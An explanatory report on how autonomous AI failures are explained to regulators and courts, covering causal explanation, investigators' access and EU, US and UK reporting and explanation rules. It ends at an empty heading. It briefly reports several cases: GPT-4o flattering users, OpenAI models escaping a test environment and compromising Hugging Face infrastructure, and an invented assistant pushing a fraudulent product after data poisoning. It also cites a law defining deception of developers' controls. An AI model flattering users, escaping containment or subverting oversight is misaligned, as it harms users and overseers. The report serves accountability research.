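# Explaining Autonomous AI Systems After They Fail, for Regulators and Courts

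## What explaining a failed autonomous system involves

A post-incident explanation is an account, given after a failure, of what a system did, what caused it and what would have prevented it. Accident investigators have produced such accounts for aircraft and industrial plants for decades. Autonomous AI systems, which act without a person approving each step, are harder to explain because most of them are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. A delivery drone, a self-driving car or a software agent with access to a company's bank account can cause harm in ways that its makers did not foresee and cannot easily explain. Regulators, courts, victims and insurers still have to decide what happened and who is responsible.

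*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a study led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates the difficulty of explaining a failure with a hypothetical drone accident that has several possible causes. A drone is delivering a parcel to a suburban house on a windy, cloudy day. It checks that the landing spot is clear and starts to descend. A child playing in the next garden hears it and runs towards it. The drone fails to abort the landing properly, hits and seriously injures the child, and then crashes into a parked car. The obstacle detector may have missed the child, perhaps because training images of small objects on the ground were mislabelled. The control software may have reacted too slowly. The weather may have worsened after take-off, with no self-check on board and no operator stepping in. Or somebody may have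 attacked the drone's sensors or software.

Four parties now want an explanation. The aviation regulator needs to know whether to ground identical drones that are still flying. The child's parents, as claimants, ask whether the drone was defective or somebody was careless, and whether that caused the injury. The manufacturer's lawyer looks for a cause outside the product, such as the delivery company's decision to fly in that wind, and for proof that the drone performed as well as anyone could expect. An insurer asks which policy covers the claim, whom it can recover the money from, and how often such accidents will happen.

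### Four things that people call an explanation

The simplest explanation of a failure is a record of events in order. For a drone, this would include its position, the wind speed, the obstacles its software listed and the commands sent to its rotors. Sometimes such a record is nearly enough. On 21 December 2024, several drones in a light show over a lake in Orlando, Florida, collided and fell, and one struck a child in the face and chest. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents in the United States, describes ordinary errors. The operator had launched 500 drones without sending them the file that held their final flight paths. By the operator's own reading of the logs, the show's layout was also 7 degrees out of alignment, which brought the safety boundary too close to the audience. Because these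 drones flew paths fixed in advance, a list of what the crew had and had not loaded is nearly enough to identify the cause.

A record explains less in the case of the delivery drone. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that if the software keeps a list of moving obstacles, an expert can check whether the child is on it. A list without the child would show that the drone failed to detect her, but not why. Some designs have no such list because they use a single network to turn raw sensor data into rotor commands, with no stage in between that an expert could read.

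Asking why the drone missed her means asking for the cause inside the system, which can be explained in two ways. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes necessary explanations from sufficient ones. A necessary explanation identifies elements of the failed run whose removal would have avoided the outcome. A sufficient explanation identifies elements that are enough to reproduce it. Neither follows from the other. Suppose the drone would have aborted in still air. The wind is then part of a necessary explanation, but wind alone would not reproduce the crash, which might require the wind, the grey light and a small running figure together.

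The organisational cause of a failure lies in the decisions of the people who built, approved and flew the system. Investigators need to ask who chose the training images, and why the delivery company had no rule for calling a drone back when the wind rose. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is the classic case. Foam came off the external tank 81.7 seconds into the flight and breached the heat shield on the left wing. In the executive summary of its report, carried by Spaceflight Now, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) gave organisational factors as much weight as the foam. These included relying on past success instead of testing, and barriers that kept safety information from reaching the people who needed it. Flight recorders don't capture that sort of evidence, so *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that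 companies preserve records of design changes, safeguards and approval routes alongside the technical logs.

A justification is an argument that the decision was acceptable by some standard. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, argue that lawyers who ask what happened and why are mostly asking what ought to have happened. A doctor's wrong diagnosis does not by itself prove a breach of duty, because some careful diagnoses turn out wrong. They write two accounts of an imagined crash in which a car hits a pedestrian, one for a self-driving car and one for a human driver. In the self-driving car's account, which engineers have to assemble, the software first rates the object 82% likely to be a plastic bag, later rates it 91% likely to be a person, and brakes too late. The human driver also mistook the pedestrian for a bag, because of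 the pedestrian's flapping coat, but adds that another driver would have done the same.

That last remark is the justification, and the machine's account has nothing like it. Reed and colleagues think the two accounts are more alike than they look, since a court must also judge how likely the driver's memory is to be right. That seems correct about establishing the facts, but it is less reassuring about the standard of conduct because, as they say, people know how a driver ought to behave and are far less sure how an AI system should.

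Any of the four can exist without the others. The delivery company could have a perfect second-by-second log and not know why the network missed the child. Engineers might trace the miss to a shortage of small children in the training images without establishing who knew about the shortage. An inspector could establish, without examining the software, that the company had no rule for recalling drones in high winds. The manufacturer's lawyer could argue that the drone has fewer accidents than human pilots, which is a justification of sorts but doesn't explain what caused the failure.

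### Why learned systems resist explanation

A bug in hand-written code can be hard to find, but once it is found, engineers can point to the code that caused the failure. On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template that defined 21 input fields when the code supplied only 20. Earlier tests had put a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st field, so the program never read it. The July update required a comparison with a specific value in that field, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed the computer. Within days engineers had added the missing check, and the company could state that this particular failure would not recur.

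After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, the model flattered its users excessively. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company's best explanation was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the flattery. That explanation is a hypothesis, and nobody can point to a line of code that caused the failure.

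There is no such line of code because nobody wrote one. Training adjusts a very large number of parameters until the outputs fit the data, and the system's behaviour comes from all of them acting together. Fernández Llorca and colleagues observe that even the system's creators, with access to the code, parameters and data, may be unable to see how these combine into a decision. Training finds statistical patterns, which need not match any cause in the world. Reed and colleagues suggest that rules extracted from an image-recognition network might be conditions on the colour value of a pixel at a certain position. CrowdStrike could compare the 21 input fields it had defined with the 20 its code supplied, but the drone's engineers have no written rule about children to compare with what the drone did.

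A barely visible change in the input can also produce a very different output if the training data were sparse or the model fitted them too closely. The same drone might have aborted safely in slightly different weather, and the manufacturer may well present evidence of this.

Running the system again may not reproduce the failure, even with the same input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list what else the result may depend on: the model version, the settings, the random seed, the state of any documents and tools the system consulted, and how the provider routed the request. A successful rerun therefore does not prove that the system worked properly during the incident. The provider may also have updated or retired the model since then without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators lack a verifiable,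 time-stamped link between a harmful act and the exact version and configuration that produced it. Systems that keep learning in service would make the problem harder, although Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect safety rules to keep that feature out of products like drones.

### Who can examine what

How many of these difficulties an investigator can overcome depends on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access and illustrate them with an invented financial firm. The firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product.

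| Access | What the investigator holds | Usual holder | Finding in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Model weights, training data, training records | The model's developer | Poisoned training examples lie behind the behaviour (high confidence) |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool use, but no weights or training data | A company using someone else's model | A corrupted document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured (medium confidence) |
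| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | An outside regulator or response team | The harmful pattern is real, but its source stays unknown (low confidence) |

The table's confidence grades are illustrative, not measured, and real access is patchier than the table shows. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the model's instructions. White-box access does not guarantee an answer, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat techniques that trace behaviour to training data as indicators, not automatic proof.

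They also point out that the text and data a model is processing when it acts may be lost once the request ends, unless someone had switched on logging. Weights and training data last for years and often bear most directly on the cause, but the provider holds them, and the injured party usually has the least access. Even the drone's manufacturer has only grey- or black-box access to the part that probably failed if it bought the obstacle detector from a supplier.

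### How much of the mechanism a court needs

Much of this opacity may not matter in law. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a paper from a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, argues that a court needs to know the factors behind a decision and their effect. It does not need the flow of bits through the machine, just as nobody asks a human decision-maker for the flow of signals through her neurons. An explanation should therefore answer at least one of three questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar-looking cases come out differently?

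An investigator can often find out whether a factor affected a system's decision without examining its internals, by changing that factor and keeping the other inputs the same. If a lender's system refuses an applicant and then accepts the same application with only the race changed, race played a part in the refusal. The court can get the explanation it needs without the lender revealing its trade secrets.

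The value of an explanation then depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what actually produced the output rather than what sounds plausible. Doshi-Velez and colleagues define a measurable version. The system turns an input *x* into a prediction *ŷ*, and a separate, readable rule turns the same *x* into *ỹ*. The rule is locally faithful if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree at *x* and still agree when *x* changes slightly.

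Designers must store the inputs to each decision, or nobody can reconstruct it after a failure. The relevant factors should also be known in advance, because nobody can look for proxies for age in data that never included age. In litigation, however, those factors usually emerge afterwards. A drone's decisions are harder to explain because its inputs are pixels and laser returns. To test how it would have responded to a slightly taller child, an expert can't simply edit a height value; someone has to construct the altered scene. Confidence in such explanations also rests on the assumption that AI systems run reproducibly, which suits a fixed loan model better than an agent built on a language model.

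The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects attempts to explain black-box models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation produced by a second model must be wrong somewhere, because a second model that matched the original everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the system 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person relying on it cannot tell which.

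Rudin argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them, so agreement is not the right test. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with it. Because of that correlation, a second model that uses race directly could still predict COMPAS's outputs fairly well, but it would be wrong about COMPAS's use of race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook such a model for an explanation of COMPAS when it accused the tool of bias. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a person who challenges the output of LIME or SHAP, two common explanation tools, is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself.

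She proposes using models that people can read from the start. She reports that three rules using only age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. This result contradicts the common view, repeated in *Towards an Accountability Framework for AI* (Boch, Hohma and Trauth, 2022), that transparent models are easy to understand but limited in performance. Her evidence is strong for models that use tables of meaningful facts about people. For images, she concedes that deep learning has major advantages and that interpretability is much harder to define, though she believes designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. A drone navigates with cameras and lasers, so her case is weakest for the kind of system the child's parents would most want it to cover.

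Rudin's objection also applies more strongly to second models fitted to a system's outputs than to direct tests of the system. If COMPAS ignores race, changing the race in a defendant's file does not change the score, which shows that an explanation attributing the score to race is wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' method would have caught the error Rudin describes, if somebody could run altered files through the real COMPAS. Her advice to choose a readable model can help only whoever approves the next drone, because this one has already crashed. The investigator has to test that drone, which requires the same version of its software and the sensor data from the landing.

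## What statutes let regulators demand after a failure

The manufacturer of the delivery drone may prefer to keep its software and sensor data private, but statutes sometimes override that preference by requiring companies to keep certain records, report certain failures and explain certain decisions to the people affected. A statute may require a record of what the system did, an account of what caused the harm, or the reasons for a decision. Companies can usually provide the record, but with a learned system they may be unable to determine what caused the harm, even if they are willing to comply.

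The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether it treated a job applicant or a benefit claimant unfairly. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring credit or marking exams. The second can include AI safety components in products, such as medical devices, that are regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it.

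### Logs

Article 12, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists specific data to log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

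For everything else, the provider decides which events are relevant. A credit-scoring company might log the time, the score and the software version but not the figures the applicant submitted. It is debatable whether this log would satisfy Article 12. Without the applicant's figures, no one could change one of them and run the application again, which is the test Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend.

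Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short, since injured people commonly have years to sue. By contrast, providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. An investigator who arrives in the second year after a failure may therefore find a full description of the system's design but no record of what the system did when it failed.

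### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules, in the country where the incident happened. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

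*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the time limits for reporting. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If someone died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

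The causal test requires a provider to judge only whether its system probably contributed to the harm, which it can often do from logs without knowing why the system behaved as it did. If an electricity company's learned controller disconnects a district and damages the network, the provider may know two days later only that the controller sent the command. It can still comply, because paragraph 5 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. The text sets no deadline for the complete report, so in practice the authority can count on an early record of the incident and a suspected link to the system, but may not learn the cause until much later.

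The outer reporting deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so it can't postpone its report by prolonging its causal analysis. It still has some room to argue that no serious incident occurred, because the definition contains a causal phrase ("directly or indirectly leads to"). A lender, for example, might blame a wrongful refusal on the employee who relied on the score. The word "indirectly" weakens that argument, but the Act doesn't define how remote a cause may be. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* makes the related criticism that authorities have no uniform way to assess when an incident is serious enough to report.

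How much proof of causation a provider should have before reporting an incident depends on the purpose of the report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists several aims, starting with an early warning system for authorities and clear accountability for providers. Early warning works best if providers report before they have strong evidence. Holding them accountable requires stronger evidence, so Article 73 also requires providers to investigate after they report.

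Paragraph 6 sets out that duty. The provider must, without delay, investigate the incident and the system, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, and must inform them before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to leaving an accident scene undisturbed, but the provider only has to inform the authorities, not obtain their permission. Read literally, the rule applies only to investigations, so an ordinary update could still overwrite the old version. The paragraph also does not require the provider to keep a copy of the model as it stood at the time of the incident, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun's work suggests that such a copy is what investigators most often lack.

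Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report. Under the draft guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. A deployer normally has logs and prompts but no weights, so its report could hardly go beyond a record of events. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. It may be able to take a learned system off the market in that time, but it will seldom be able to understand how the system works.

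### Products outside the incident rules

Article 73 would not apply to the drone. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by Section B of Annex I from nearly all of the Act, including incident reporting. Section B covers unmanned aircraft, cars, trains and ships' equipment, which have their own safety regulators. Neither the child's parents nor a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Europe could cite an AI Act incident report.

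Parts of the Act may still reach these products through their own rules. The Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 12, so future drones may have to keep automatic logs, but the aviation provision does not refer to Article 73. The Omnibus also moved industrial machinery into Section B, and by 2 August 2028 the machinery rules must also reflect the Act's provisions on log retention and incident reports. A factory robot could then be subject to a version of Article 73 while a delivery drone is not, unless the aviation rules supply an equivalent.

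Some providers of high-risk systems outside Section B also have a narrower reporting duty. If the provider of an Annex III system already reports incidents under an equivalent EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices, so if a surgical robot injures a patient, the main report goes to the authorities under medical device law.

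### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus postponed many of these duties. The amended Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, sets the new dates. The sections containing Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I, so the Act does not yet require any provider or deployer to keep logs.

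Articles 73 and 86, the second of which gives individuals a right to an explanation, are not on the postponed list, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they have almost nothing to apply to at present, so either would be hard to enforce. Both concern high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, Article 6, is among the postponed provisions. As amended, Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems placed on the market before the new dates unless the design changes significantly afterwards, and every system now in use is older than those dates. The law firm Cooley includes neither article in its list of duties that kept their original schedule.

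The exemption for older systems will outlast the postponement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that Annex III systems on the market before December 2027 come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore harm applicants in 2030 without any duty to log or report, if its design stayed the same. The amendments do not settle whether retraining a model on new data counts as a change of design. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

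The guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished, as far as the European Commission's publications show. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement released only a draft and a reporting template, on 26 September 2025, and invited comments until 7 November. Providers should treat the guidance as provisional until the Commission adopts a final text.

The powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, grew in 2026. It now has exclusive charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot run by the company that trained its model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group will send their incident reports to the AI Office instead of to a national authority. The Office may order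 a company to give it access to a system "and explanations relating to" it, and to retain data and documents. It may also enter premises, copy records and question staff. The amended Act doesn't define an explanation, so the Office could in principle ask how a model produced an output. A company can be fined for refusing or misleading the Office, but a fine can't produce an explanation if the company doesn't know the answer.

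The amendments also bar the AI Office from using information collected under these powers for anything other than the purposes of the Act. Someone suing the company will need another way to get the same evidence, such as the disclosure rules of the new Product Liability Directive.

### Incident duties for the largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act currently imposes the strongest incident duty. It applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out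 that the Commission's draft guidance does not address the Article 55 duty, which is separate from Article 73.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the detail. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises its Commitment 9, under which signatories set up processes to track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance. Its deadlines for the first report are similar to those in Article 73: two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, sends a final report within 60 days of resolving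 it, and keeps the documentation for at least five years.

The code is more specific about causes than most of the rules discussed here. A report should set out the chain of events that led to the harm and the evidence that the model was involved. It should also include a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. Even so, a company could give a complete answer with prompts, outputs and a list of failed filters. "Factors" might include something in the training data or the network, but the code doesn't require companies to trace an output back that far, and OpenAI's difficulty in explaining GPT-4o's flattery suggests that they often couldn't.

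In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that providers had to report this incident but may not have to report similar ones in future.

In practice, the Commission mostly asks about numbers and conduct. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. As reported, none of these questions is about the internal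 cause of a particular failure. Uuk also summarises an open letter that raises a more basic concern: the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU cannot yet check those declarations well.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

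The statute defines an incident narrowly. Stealing a model's weights, tampering with them, or losing control of a model counts only if death or bodily injury results. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Even without injury, an incident occurs if a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, the break-in might therefore count only if the agent had also deceived its developer.

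A report under SB 53 gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to identify a cause. Deception is a partial exception, because the developer has to form some view of what the model was doing before it can say that the model deceived anyone.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, the act closely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers don't have to report to New York yet. A developer can describe an incident within three days but can rarely explain it that soon. Both states evidently want early notice of incidents, and their laws leave it to the authorities to ask for an explanation afterwards.

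### Crashes on the road

In the United States, manufacturers and operators must report crashes of automated vehicles under an order rather than a general AI law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued this Standing General Order in 2021 and amended it in 2025. It covers self-driving vehicles and cars with advanced driver assistance, which a human driver must still supervise. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning of them. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Companies must report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly.

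The order avoids the causal question that complicates Article 73. A crash is reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whoever was at fault. The reports therefore include crashes in which another driver rear-ends a self-driving taxi waiting at a red light. This makes the figures a poor guide to blame, but a company cannot keep a crash out of them by deciding that its software did nothing wrong. A crash is also reportable if a driver-assistance system hands control back just before the impact.

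The reporting form records the vehicle, place, time, speed, weather, road, injuries and damage, and includes a written narrative of the crash. Companies need not explain why the software braked late or failed to identify a person, although NHTSA can open an investigation and demand more information.

The public gets less information than NHTSA does. A company may claim confidentiality for the version of the automation system, for whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and for the narrative. Outsiders would need these entries most to work out a cause. Without the version, they can't tell whether two crashes involved the same software, and without the narrative, they have a list of circumstances but no account of what happened. Tesla has redacted its narratives.

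Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors of automated vehicle incidents, who resemble the investigators of air and rail accidents. Their purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks from these vehicles, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability. They can enter premises, examine vehicles and equipment, and require people to answer questions and hand over information. Each self-driving vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how it drives. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives it false safety information, and the offence is more serious if somebody then dies or is badly hurt.

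The inspectors have a broader task than people who read the American crash forms. An inquiry into risk can cover the technical fault, the training of the company's staff and the decision to approve the vehicle, so it can include the organisational causes that the Columbia investigators stressed. Like those investigators, the inspectors need to explain the cause well enough to act on it, which may take much less than a description of the network's internal workings. The government has planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have not yet shown how much they can find out about a learned system.

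### Reasons owed to the person affected

Some laws give a right to the individual instead of the regulator. Article 86 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer of an Annex III system. The right applies when the deployer has made a decision based on the system's output, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article sets no deadline.

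The right to explanation covers the deployer's decision, not the model's computation. A bank could explain that the credit score counted most, that an employee reviewed it, and that low income and two missed payments decided the outcome. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That is a higher standard than the statute's text sets, and perhaps a better one, because an applicant who learns that the missed payments mattered can check whether she missed them.

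Article 86's right to an explanation suits someone refused a loan or a job, but it offers little to people hurt in accidents. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists exclusions, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The child in the garden was also not the subject of a deployer's decision under Annex III.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely provides it for fully automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", normally within a month of asking. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the individual result or only a general description of the system. In an opinion quoted by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Advocate General Pikamäe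 read it as covering both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result". An Advocate General's opinion advises the EU Court of Justice but does not bind it.

The Court gave its own interpretation on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached that result. An Austrian court held that the agency had not told her enough, and the dispute then became about exactly what it had to tell her.

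The Court of Justice held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies, because an ordinary person could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and the agency could produce it by running altered versions of her file, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend.

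The words "actually applied" are as important as the suggestion about altered data, because they rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. In effect, they require explanations to be faithful, though the Court did not use that term. A credit agency would risk breaching this requirement if it described a simplified second model to its customers instead of the one it used, the practice Rudin criticises, and the customers would be unlikely to notice.

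The Court held that an agency cannot refuse an explanation simply by invoking trade secrecy, and that EU law precludes a national rule that bars access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The customer has no automatic right to the secret. An agency that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much she may see. An official can therefore compare the agency's explanation with material that the customer never sees. This makes the faithfulness requirement somewhat enforceable, but only if the official has the expertise to make the comparison.

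The GDPR right normally depends on a decision made solely by automated means. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so the right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Article 86 goes further because it covers deployers who only base their decision on a system's output. But for the reasons given above, it still covers almost no cases, so for now Europeans have to rely on the GDPR.

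American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to achieve a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered and include every factor that was a principal reason.

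Under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also gives a method for choosing the reasons. For each factor, the lender averages the points earned by applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark. The principal reasons are the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. This method is a simple form of feature attribution, which divides a result into shares credited to the inputs, and lawyers accepted it decades before the current research on the subject.

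Regulation B's requirement that lenders give specific reasons works well for a scorecard that adds up points. In a learned model, the effect of income may depend on age, debt and many other inputs, so different reasonable methods can rank the reasons differently. Regulation B has no exception for such models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, told lenders in 2022 that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender that cannot work out its reasons is therefore not supposed to use the model, so this old rule has more influence over the choice of model than the newer AI laws do.

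### How far the law reaches into the model

Almost none of these provisions require a company to describe how its model turned an input into an output. Regulators can obtain access in some cases, but they then have to explain the system's behavior themselves. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, authorities may demand a high-risk system's training data and, if documents and tests have proved insufficient, its source code. For a learned system, the source code may be of little help without the trained parameters. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model directly.

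This restraint is defensible, since regulators and refused borrowers, like the courts that Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss, can usually act without an explanation of the model's inner workings. The lack of a general duty to keep records is a more serious gap. Nearly every causal account listed here depends on logs and model versions, and no general AI law in the EU yet requires anyone to keep them.

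| Rule | Who must explain, and to whom | Time limit | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep logs | At least six months' retention | Record | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider to national authority, or to the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Record first, cause later | Formally applies, with almost no systems to apply to |
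| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | None stated | Reasons, and the system's role | Formally applies, with almost no systems to apply to |
| AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Provider of the largest models to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Record and root cause | Applies and is enforceable; the code is voluntary |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Company controlling the data to the person affected | Normally one month | Procedure and principles actually applied | Applies |
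| US crash-reporting order | Manufacturers and operators to NHTSA | Five days, or monthly | Record | Amended version dates from 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Short record | Applies |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models to the state | 72 hours | Short record | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US credit-refusal rule | Lender to applicant | 30 days | Specific principal reasons | Applies |
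| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Companies and witnesses to inspectors | As the inspectors require | Cause, without blame | Full implementation planned for late 2027 |

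## How rules of proof reward or penalise explanation in court

The laws on records and reports do little for the parents of the child hit by the delivery drone, because most of them exclude drones or do not apply yet. The parents will have to sue for compensation, and the outcome will depend largely on the rules of proof, which determine who must prove each fact and who loses if nobody can. The manufacturer benefits when nobody can explain the failure if the parents must prove why the drone failed, but it has a reason to look for an explanation if it must prove that the drone was safe.

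### What a claimant has to prove

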